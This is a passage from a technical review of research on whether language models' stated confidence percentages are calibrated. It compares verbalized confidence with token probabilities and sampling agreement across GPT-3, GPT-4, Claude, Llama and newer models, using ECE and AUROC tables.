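Neither result shows that GPT-3 used this information when it wrote a percentage. The embeddings came from another version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. Lin and colleagues expect the original model's embeddings to give similar results. But a model trained to group similar texts should be especially good at representing the type of question, and a probe could predict many outcomes from the type alone.

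The paper's other argument is that the 50-example prompt worked, even though it was probably too short to teach GPT-3 new signs of difficulty. GPT-3 may therefore have already had useful information, but that could have been general knowledge about which sums are hard. The paper calls the evidence for pre-existing features "tentative", and the slides' answer to the question is "Maybe".

### Judging the question or judging the answer

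The most serious objection is that GPT-3 could match the sub-task labels perfectly by recognising the type of question and ignoring its own answer. *ConfTuner* criticises such labels because they assume that all questions in a group are equivalent.

Even a separate label for each question would leave part of the problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that if the label is the model's success rate on a question, right and wrong answers to that question get the same label. They therefore average the success rate with the outcome of the particular answer. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers are labeled 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The average label is still 60%, but the labels now encourage the model to base its confidence on the particular answer as well as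 the question.

Knowing which types of question one gets wrong is a kind of self-knowledge. Someone who says "I'm bad at long division" may be right without checking any particular sum. But Lin and colleagues claim more than this, since they describe GPT-3 as sensitive to uncertainty in its own answers. The training labels also gave GPT-3's accuracy on the training types, so only its percentages on new types could show even this kind of self-knowledge.

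A model can also seem to know its own uncertainty when it is only estimating how hard a question is in general. Kadavath and colleagues worried that this might be true of models they trained to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know", as distinct from P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is true.

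"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge by comparing two models of the same size and design, A and B, trained on different text. On trivia questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was 46.3%, compared with 40.8% on questions that only B got right. B's averages were 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. Each model's P(IK) therefore partly reflected what that model knew, but the difference was only about six points.

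In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) make a related distinction between awareness of the question and awareness of the model. If a model is good at science and weak at history, a predictor can predict its hallucinations well just by recognising the subject. They propose subtracting the score a predictor could get from the question alone and treating the remainder as the model's awareness of itself.

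They also prefer to make the prediction before the model answers, because judging a finished answer is partly a test of reading comprehension. If GPT-3 gave a wrong sum a low percentage, it might have spotted the error on reading the sum, as it could in someone else's work. Kadavath and colleagues note that their own models had no way to tell text they had written from text someone else had supplied. A low percentage for a wrong answer would show that GPT-3 was judging the answer, but not that it was reporting doubt it had while producing the answer.

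### Tests that could tell them apart

A simple test would compare the model's stated confidence in right and wrong answers within each sub-task. Suppose a model gets 90% of one type of question right and 10% of another, with equal numbers of each, and always states its accuracy on the question's type as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all the questions is 0.90. Within each type, the AUROC is 0.50 because every answer gets the same confidence. A score above 0.50 within the types would mean that the model was using something more specific than the type.

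Lin and colleagues had the data for this comparison but don't report it. Their account of when they stopped training does offer a clue. Within a sub-task where GPT-3's accuracy is p, the Brier score of its stated confidence is

average squared distance from the label + p(1 − p) − 2 × covariance,

where the covariance is positive if right answers tend to get higher percentages than wrong ones. The researchers stopped because GPT-3 was matching the labels more closely without improving its Brier score. If the first term was falling, the covariance must have been falling too. This suggests that GPT-3 could distinguish some of its right answers from its wrong ones within a sub-task, and that further training on the labels was wearing this ability away.

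This evidence is weak, because the paper gives no figures for the change. The training also rewarded GPT-3 for writing the exact label, and a model can get better at that without its percentages getting closer to the labels on average. But the evidence fits Lin and colleagues' account better than the idea that GPT-3 had learned only to recognise types of question.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, made a similar comparison with four much newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method estimates a model's confidence from its past success on similar tasks where it stated a similar confidence. They rated each task's difficulty by how many of the other three models solved it, and found that the method could still separate right from wrong attempts at tasks with the same rating. When they removed stated confidence from the lookup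 of past tasks, the method's average AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.741 on six sets of reasoning, coding and image questions, so stated confidence added information that the task description did not. However, the control for difficulty is coarse, with only four levels.

Another test keeps the question the same and changes the answer. One could show the trained GPT-3 "10 × 10 = 100" and then "10 × 10 = 90" and see whether its percentage changed. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) ran this kind of test on two small chat models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected up to 30 answers to each question and measured how much the probabilities of the possible confidence levels changed from one answer to another. For a large share of the pairs of answers, the probabilities hardly changed. Some of those pairs may have been two wordings of the same answer, or two equally bad answers, for which the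 confidence shouldn't change much.

The same team then fine-tuned models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same trivia question, so recognising the question did not help. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on trivia, and from 0.51 to 0.69 on exam questions it had not trained on. Models can therefore learn to take the answer into account when training requires it, but GPT-3's training labels did not require this.

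Lin and colleagues suggest testing reinforcement learning, questions that need long answers, and models that have a better grasp of probability before fine-tuning. They also propose studying whether models use their uncertainty to make decisions, and not only to report beliefs. If GPT-3 stated 30% confidence in an answer but then relied on that answer as if it were certain, it would be hard to accept the 30% as a report of its own uncertainty.

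## Chat models' stated percentages compared with their answer probabilities

Lin and colleagues had to train GPT-3 before it stated useful percentages. By 2023 the most widely used language models were chat models. Base models' answer probabilities are well calibrated, but the extra training that chat models receive had made theirs less so. Yet chat models often stated percentages that were better calibrated than their answer probabilities, without any training for the task.

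Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that a base model's token probabilities could be well calibrated. They gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and compared the probability of each letter with how often that option was right. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG-bench, a mixed collection of tests, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It also did well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people would answer with common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples.

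Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration, because the model seldom chose that option. The model was good at comparing concrete options but worse at judging whether any of them was right.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was significantly less so. Both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, which suggests that post-training changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge. Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model whose answer probabilities were generally better calibrated in the base version than in the chat version.

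### Why chat training upsets the probabilities

A base model trains on the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. Suppose it gives 70% to its top answer on each of a group of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. If each answer counts simply as right or wrong, the average penalty is 0.696, and it would fall to 0.673 if the model gave 60% instead. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training on text leaves few such easy improvements to make. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

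Their argument extends from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers, provided the model can predict before its first word how likely it is to give each answer. They tested this with sampling agreement, taking 50 samples per question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics when they answered straight away, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many chat models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

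Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to maximise reward. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right, answer B has a 40% chance, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that gives A on 60% of its attempts and B on the rest earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. If it always gives A, it earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. RLHF likewise favours a single preferred answer, whether or not it is right.

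The tests that developers use to compare models may add to the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher if it always guesses than if it abstains when unsure.

Researchers disagree about which stage of chat training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a base model on examples of requests and replies, and reports that RLHF added little further harm. Nakkiran's team compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the one fine-tuned on examples stayed fairly well calibrated. Calibration worsened with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The different results may come from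 the examples used in fine-tuning. The 2023 paper found that poorly distributed synthetic data did more harm, and a model that learns from unrepresentative examples may become calibrated to those examples instead of to the questions people ask.

### Asking five chat models

Tian and colleagues tested whether a chat model could avoid this damage by writing down its confidence. They used GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat, without training any of them. The models gave short answers, with no options to choose from, to 1,000 questions from TriviaQA (written by trivia enthusiasts), 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

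The researchers estimated probabilities by sampling instead of using token probabilities. Their label probability is the share of ten attempts that gave the most common answer. For the "Is True" probability, a version of P(True), they sampled one answer and counted how often the model classified it as true over repeated prompts.

The other methods asked the model to state its confidence. In the one-stage version, the model gave its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 in the same reply. In the two-stage version, it answered first, and a second message asked for the probability. With either version, the model could also be asked for two or four guesses, each with its own probability. This is called top-k prompting, where k is the number of guesses. The guess with the highest probability counts as the answer. The researchers also tried chain of thought, in which the model explains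 its reasoning before it answers.

The last group of methods used phrases, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". To turn these into numbers, the researchers used a social media survey in which 123 people gave a probability for each phrase. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* later drew on the same survey for its probability ranges, in which "highly likely" covers 87–99%, "likely" 75–86%, "probably" 63–74% and "unlikely" 18–39%.

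Tian's team also tried replacing the survey number for each phrase with the model's accuracy when it used that phrase on other questions from the same set.

### How much the percentages helped

The table shows the ECE for the label probability and for percentages stated in one stage.

| Model | Questions | Label probability | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
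| GPT-3.5 | SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5 | TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1 | SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.207 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1 | TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.372 |
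| Claude 2 | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Claude 2 | SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 |
| Claude 2 | TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.359 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B | TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 70B | SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| Llama 2 70B | TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.340 | 0.231 |

According to the paper's abstract, stated confidence often halves the ECE. With a single guess, it did so in only three of the fifteen rows, all on TriviaQA. In three other rows, two for Claude 1 and one for Claude 2, the stated percentages were worse than the label probability. With four guesses, the ECE at least halved in eight rows. The claim therefore depends on the four-guess prompt, and even that never halved the ECE for Claude 1.

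GPT-3.5's stated percentages lost much of their advantage over its label probabilities when requested in a second message. With one guess, their ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.068 to 0.131, close to the label probability's 0.140. On SciQ it rose to 0.340, well above the label probability's 0.256. None of the three versions of chain of thought tested helped. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated percentages also depend on the prompt's wording, such as whether it asks for a "probability" or a "confidence" and on what scale, though larger models gave more stable percentages.

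Tian and colleagues conclude that models express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, both GPT models had a lower ECE with numbers when they gave four guesses, but when they gave only one, phrases converted to probabilities using the survey's values did better. For instance, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ was 0.148 with phrases and 0.201 with a single percentage.

Replacing the survey's values with measured accuracy usually lowered the ECE further, but this requires questions with known answers and doesn't change the phrase the reader sees. It also gave Llama 2 an ECE of 0.019 on SciQ, the lowest of any untreated method in the study, but the resulting confidence ranked answers worse than every other measure reported for Llama 2 on that dataset.

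The study's measure of ranking, which it calls AUC, is the model's accuracy when it answers only the questions on which it is most confident, averaged over every possible cut-off from answering almost nothing to answering everything. It is a different measure from the AUROC, and it improves both when confidence ranks the answers better and when the model gets more answers right.

On TriviaQA and SciQ, the AUC changed much less than the ECE. When GPT-3.5 stated one percentage, its AUC was 0.879 on TriviaQA and 0.744 on SciQ, compared with 0.869 and 0.752 using the label probability. The AUC fell on both sets for Claude 1 and Llama 2, and Claude 1's dropped from 0.786 to 0.663 on SciQ. Stated percentages were thus better calibrated for most models, but they were usually little better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, and they were worse for Claude 1 and Llama 2.

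On TruthfulQA, by contrast, GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.462 to 0.622 and Claude 2's from 0.319 to 0.573. A misconception repeated in all ten samples has a label probability of 100%, but a model can still state a lower percentage for it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also used less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, so they seem to have partly detected that the questions were tricky. Even so, GPT-4's single percentages were off by 35 points on average, and chat models were also overconfident in broader tests.

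### Why listing alternatives helps

Tian and colleagues borrowed the idea of asking for several guesses from psychologists, who had found that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar in base models. When they showed a model five of its own answers to a question before asking whether a particular one was true, its P(True) became a better guide to whether that answer was correct, on questions with short answers.

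A list also limits the total confidence a model should give its guesses. If "Paris" gets 80%, the other answers should share the remaining 20%, but a model that judges one answer at a time has no such limit to follow. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked chat models about each option of a four-option question separately. Only one option could be right, but when they presented the options as the model's own answers, the total confidence averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

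Listing guesses seems to work mainly by lowering the percentages. When GPT-3.5 went from one guess to four on SciQ, its ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.065, but its AUC rose only from 0.744 to 0.763. On TruthfulQA, its ECE nearly halved while its AUC fell from 0.545 to 0.455. Lower percentages don't help a model that is already well calibrated, which may be why GPT-4's ECE on TriviaQA got worse with four guesses.

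Newer work suggests that the exact number of guesses matters little. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), a paper on stating a probability for every option, reports results for top-k prompting on the small model Qwen3-4B. The ECE on multiple-choice exam questions was still large whether the model gave two guesses (0.230), four (0.233) or all the options (0.216).

### What remains after temperature scaling

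If a list of guesses mainly lowers the percentages, a simple correction afterwards might do the same job. The usual choice is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective on image and document classifiers. It replaces each probability pᵢ with

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T),

where T, the temperature, is a single number fitted on questions with known answers. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and the most likely option stays the same. If a model gives four options 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the first to about 68%.

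Kadavath and colleagues applied this temperature to an RLHF model that looked badly miscalibrated. The same value largely fixed its calibration on three tests, so RLHF had mostly exaggerated the model's preferences without changing their order. They warn that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that no temperature can correct.

Temperature scaling can also adjust a single stated percentage if the remainder is treated as the probability of being wrong. At a temperature of 2.5, 90% becomes about 71%. But no positive temperature can move a percentage across 50%, so scaling can't correct a model that states 90% confidence in answers that are right 40% of the time.

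Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature for each method on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest. The next table compares the label probability with a single percentage stated in one stage, using averages over their five models.

| Average over five models | TriviaQA, label | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, label | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, label | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
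| ECE, unscaled | 0.106 | 0.057 | 0.228 | 0.220 | 0.428 | 0.382 |
| ECE, scaled | 0.091 | 0.062 | 0.172 | 0.076 | 0.337 | 0.167 |
| Brier score, scaled | 0.126 | 0.142 | 0.217 | 0.213 | 0.369 | 0.247 |
| AUC | 0.896 | 0.870 | 0.765 | 0.735 | 0.405 | 0.531 |

Stated percentages still have a lower ECE than the label probability after scaling, and their advantage grows on SciQ and TruthfulQA. With one guess, the scaled ECE of the stated percentages was lower for every model on every question set. With two guesses, it was less than half that of the label probability for all five models on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but for none of them on TriviaQA.

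Stated percentages do less well on the Brier score, which rewards both good calibration and separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the label probability had the better scaled Brier score for every model except GPT-3.5. The label probability was less well calibrated, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better. On SciQ, the two methods were about equal on average. Stated percentages were clearly better only on TruthfulQA, and even there their average score of 0.247 was barely better than the 0.25 for always stating 50%.

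### Ten samples in place of token probabilities

Tian and colleagues report that a model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its "conditional probabilities". They estimate those probabilities from ten samples, so each estimate can only be a multiple of 10%. Using 20 samples with GPT-3.5 did not meaningfully improve calibration, so the small number of samples is probably not the main reason the estimates are poorly calibrated.

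The sampling settings may matter more for the Claude models. The researchers kept each company's defaults, which for Claude included a top-p of 0.7. This setting limited sampling at each step to the most likely tokens that together reached 70% of the probability. If the first token of an answer had a probability of 75%, every sample would begin with it. Ten samples could thus agree completely even though the model had given a quarter of its probability to other first tokens. The GPT models and Llama 2 had no such cut-off.

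Temperature scaling also puts the label probability at a disadvantage. If all ten samples agree, the estimate is 100%, which no temperature can change, whereas scaling would have lowered a token probability of 97%. A stated "1.0" has the same problem, but scaling can adjust a stated "0.95".

The "Is True" results show how extreme sampled probabilities can be. GPT-3.5's scaled ECE and scaled Brier score on SciQ were both 0.309. The two scores coincide when every confidence is 0% or 100%, because each wrong verdict then adds the same amount to both, so the model must have given nearly the same verdict every time it judged an answer. (The match also implies that the published ECE values are plain gaps, although the paper's definition squares them.)

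Agreement among a chat model's answers to one wording of a question can also overstate how stable its answer is. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The base model was already well calibrated on individual wordings, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording.

Tian and colleagues showed that, for several chat models of 2023, the percentages the models stated on short factual questions were better calibrated than those estimated from their repeated answers. They did not compare the stated percentages with token probabilities read directly from the model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that other studies have reached different conclusions about stated and token confidence, and that how researchers measure the two can change which looks better.

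### The same comparison in newer models

Chat training still makes token probabilities less calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The ECE of their token confidence averaged 0.06 in the base models and 0.22 in the chat models. Most of the increase remained when the chat models were run without the chat format, so it came mainly from the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that this problem will continue as long as developers optimise for accuracy and don't measure calibration.

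The chat models' stated percentages were less well calibrated than P(True) when the researchers asked for confidence in each of the four options. Average ECE was 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for P(True). This appears to reverse the 2023 result from Tian and colleagues, but they asked only about answers that the model had chosen itself. Here, three of the four options were wrong, so a model that tends to endorse whatever answer it sees would do very badly.

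Stated confidence also depended on where the answer appeared in the chat. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. The six models' stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer was in their own reply, and the difference for GPT-5.2 was 11 points. Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration without any training, but the models were still overconfident.

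## Overconfidence across five kinds of task

Tian and colleagues tested chat models on short factual questions. At about the same time, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that the percentages models state are mostly not well calibrated on questions that need reasoning or professional knowledge. Their paper, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

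The researchers tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B, a small open-weight chat model. Their eight question sets covered five kinds of task: arithmetic word problems, common sense, symbolic puzzles about dates and counting, professional law, and business ethics. Every question had a single right answer.

They describe each way of getting a confidence as a combination of a prompt, a way of drawing one or more samples, and a rule for combining the samples. Top-k prompting, for example, asks for several guesses in a single sample. None of the combinations requires training or access to token probabilities.

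### Mostly between 80% and 100%

Under the plain prompt, the model had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, without an explanation. In the paper's example, the question is how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs two blue bolts and half as many white ones. The model's output is "3, 85%".

Most stated percentages were between 80% and 100%, typically multiples of five. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy in each group was far below the stated percentage. The table shows ECE followed by AUROC for the plain prompt.

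| Questions | GPT-3 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.827 / 0.512 | 0.760 / 0.521 | 0.718 / 0.588 | 0.660 / 0.650 | 0.310 / 0.810 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.350 / 0.517 | 0.707 / 0.463 | 0.364 / 0.521 | 0.224 / 0.632 | 0.107 / 0.567 |
| Dates (symbolic) | 0.821 / 0.502 | 0.170 / 0.537 | 0.385 / 0.714 | 0.470 / 0.570 | 0.180 / 0.680 |
| Counting (symbolic) | 0.520 / 0.500 | 0.453 / 0.531 | 0.580 / 0.513 | 0.471 / 0.541 | 0.268 / 0.520 |
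| StrategyQA (common sense) | 0.418 / 0.493 | 0.425 / 0.509 | 0.262 / 0.560 | 0.260 / 0.528 | 0.161 / 0.553 |
| Sports (common sense) | 0.420 / 0.553 | 0.375 / 0.536 | 0.388 / 0.485 | 0.251 / 0.432 | 0.154 / 0.600 |
| Law | 0.478 / 0.465 | 0.452 / 0.526 | 0.422 / 0.505 | 0.443 / 0.505 | 0.173 / 0.609 |
| Business ethics | 0.323 / 0.561 | 0.346 / 0.575 | 0.365 / 0.624 | 0.234 / 0.552 | 0.085 / 0.680 |
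| Average | 0.520 / 0.513 | 0.461 / 0.525 | 0.436 / 0.564 | 0.377 / 0.551 | 0.180 / 0.627 |

GPT-3.5 got only 28% of the GSM8K problems right with this prompt, and its ECE of 0.66 implies an average confidence of about 94%. Accuracy was low partly because these problems take several steps and the prompt left the model no room to write them out, but the model did not lower its confidence to match.

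GPT-4 had by far the lowest average ECE. Its average AUROC of 0.627 was also the best, but still closer to chance than to perfect separation. When GPT-4 counted objects, its confidence was almost useless for telling right counts from wrong ones.

Newer models still state a few high numbers most of the time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on exam questions, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most common percentages made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95% most often, on 42% of questions, and was right on 85% of those.

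These gaps may be smaller than they appear. Dai and Wang report that GPT-5.2 got only 78% of GSM8K right, whereas GPT-4 got 93.6% in the 2023 study when it reasoned step by step. A fault in the scoring or the answer format could lower a model's measured accuracy and make it look more overconfident than it is.

Clustering also makes ECE less dependable. For the same GPT-5.2 answers to exam questions, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with groups of equal width and 0.051 with groups of equal size. Clustering hinders training with rewards too, since a reward can only reinforce percentages that the model writes.

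### Five ways to ask

Besides the plain prompt, Xiong and colleagues tried four prompts modelled on how people reason about their own confidence:

- Step by step: the model reasons before giving its answer and confidence.
- Self-probing: the model answers in one chat, and a fresh chat shows it the question and answer and asks how likely the answer is to be right.
- Multi-step: the model gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the researchers multiply them together.
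- Top-k: the prompt for several guesses that Tian and colleagues also tested.

The next table compares three of the five prompts on GPT-3.5.

| Questions | Plain: accuracy | Plain: ECE | Step by step: accuracy | Step by step: ECE | Top-k: accuracy | Top-k: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28% | 0.66 | 80% | 0.10 | 23% | 0.20 |
| Dates | 47% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.23 | 33% | 0.26 |
| StrategyQA | 66% | 0.26 | 68% | 0.22 | 61% | 0.14 |
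| Law | 46% | 0.44 | 52% | 0.37 | 42% | 0.17 |
| Business ethics | 67% | 0.23 | 61% | 0.30 | 67% | 0.12 |

Step-by-step reasoning improved calibration mainly by making the answers more accurate. The stated percentages stayed between 80% and 100%, so the ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose. On business ethics, accuracy dropped by six points and the ECE rose by seven.

Top-k prompting worked differently. A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most the ECE, so GPT-3.5's average confidence on GSM8K can't have been above about 43% with top-k, compared with roughly 94% for the plain prompt. Xiong and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from top-k to higher accuracy as well, but accuracy was no higher with top-k on any of the five sets. The prompt lowered the percentages instead. (Another table in the paper gives top-k an ECE of about 0.40 on GSM8K and dates.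 Even then, average confidence would have fallen by more than 20 points.)

Multiplying the confidence in each step also lowers the overall confidence. Three steps at 90% give 73%, and ten steps at 95% give 60%, even if all ten are easy. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this method reduced GPT-3.5's ECE on StrategyQA, law and ethics, but raised it on dates and more than doubled it on GSM8K.

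Self-probing gave the most consistent improvement on GPT-4, while top-k did best on GPT-3.5. Self-probing is based on the idea that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found lower confidence in answers from the user, which fits this idea, although their prompt also changed "your answer" to "the answer". Self-probing also prompts the model to reason about the answer before rating it, and this extra reasoning could explain some of the benefit.

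Giving the model a persona made little difference. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.274 when told it was "a confident GPT" and 0.281 when told it was "a cautious GPT".

Across these prompts, AUROC improved much less than ECE. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.65 to 0.55. GPT-4 got 93.6% of GSM8K right and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was good (0.064), but its stated confidence didn't help identify which answers were wrong.

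### Combining several samples

Xiong and colleagues were better at detecting wrong answers when they asked each question five times. The simplest rule for combining the five answers, sampling agreement, measures how often they agree. A second, which they call Avg-Conf, weights each answer by its stated confidence.

Suppose a model answers a question three times, giving "35" at 90%, "35" at 80% and "42" at 70%. The agreement on "35" is 2/3, or 67%. The weighted version is

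(0.9 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 71%.

If the model had given "42" only 20%, the result would be 89%. The weighting uses only the relative sizes of the percentages, so overstating or understating them all by the same factor doesn't change the result. For example, three answers of "35" at 30% each would give a combined confidence of 100%.

| GPT-3.5, average over five question sets | ECE | AUROC |
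|---|---|---|
| One sample, stated confidence | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Five samples, agreement | 0.187 | 0.730 |
| Five samples, weighted agreement | 0.148 | 0.745 |

All three rows use step-by-step reasoning. Most of the gain in AUROC came from agreement itself, and its effect varied greatly between tasks. Agreement raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on GSM8K, but only from 0.598 to 0.608 on StrategyQA. Agreement exposes only errors that vary between samples, and slips in a long calculation probably vary more than mistaken beliefs do.

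The researchers also tried to provoke disagreement in the model's answers by paraphrasing the question or adding a misleading hint such as "I think the answer might be ...". They reasoned that a confident model would not change its answer. Average AUROC was about 0.69 with paraphrases and 0.70 with hints, so neither method did better than repeating the question.

A third rule, Pair-Rank, uses only the order of the guesses in several top-k lists, not the percentages. It finds the probabilities that best explain which answers the model ranked above which. If A and B are the only answers and A comes first in four lists out of five, A gets 80%.

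On GPT-4, Pair-Rank had an average ECE of 0.069 over six question sets, compared with 0.120 for agreement and 0.115 for weighted agreement. (The paper prints 0.148 for weighted agreement, but its figures for the six sets average 0.115.) The three rules had nearly the same AUROC, at 0.676, 0.669 and 0.669. Xiong and colleagues recommend weighted agreement for detecting errors because it did best on five of the six sets. On the sixth, GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.410, worse than chance.

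A single stated percentage sometimes separates right answers from wrong ones better than repeated sampling does. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, while agreement with three further samples had 0.765 and 0.790. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three further samples repeated the mistake. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few errors.

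### How much token probabilities would help

A model's token probabilities might reveal which answers are wrong even if its words don't. According to the 2023 paper's abstract, "white-box" methods, which use these probabilities, do only narrowly better than "black-box" methods, which don't, with an AUROC of 0.605 versus 0.522.

That comparison covers only GPT-3, which gave the least informative stated confidence of the five models. It also leaves out agreement among samples, the black-box method that worked best on GPT-3.5. The gap looks narrow mainly because both methods did badly. Chance is 0.5, and the white-box figure is almost five times as far above it as the black-box figure.

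The prompt also mattered. With top-k prompting, GPT-3's stated confidence averaged 0.542 over five question sets, and the probability of its answer's tokens averaged 0.625. With step-by-step reasoning, the averages fell to 0.503 and 0.554. Access to the probabilities therefore helped GPT-3 somewhat, but did not solve the problem.

### Do models copy how people talk about confidence?

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models state high, round percentages because they imitate people. They point out that human statements of uncertainty in the training text are often inaccurate, and that people sometimes exaggerate how likely an event was after it has happened. Their own evidence is that the models' percentages resemble human habits, but they did not test where the percentages came from.

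On human habits, they cite *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), in which Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto inserted 50 different phrases before GPT-3's answers to trivia questions. GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases that expressed doubt and 40% after phrases that expressed certainty. In a popular training dataset, expressions of doubt tended to accompany answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty tended to accompany questions. This supports the idea that models follow how people use such phrases. However, a model that copied the answers on those websites should hedge more instead of claiming to be 95% sure.

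Experiments with unusual scales give better evidence that models habitually favor certain numbers. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were still multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the available numbers are. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, the models' answers clustered even closer to the top. In two open-weight models, multiples of five received more than 90% of the probability on the five most likely tokens.

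Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the training data for the source of models' stated confidence. They used OLMo models, whose training text is public. For each reply, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the stated number. They then estimated which examples had more influence by comparing how training on each example would change the model with how training on the reply would change it.

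Examples about confidence had more influence on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which fits the imitation account. Examples about the subject had more influence on two smaller OLMo models. The results barely changed when the researchers left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means the method reveals little about why a model wrote 95% instead of 60%.

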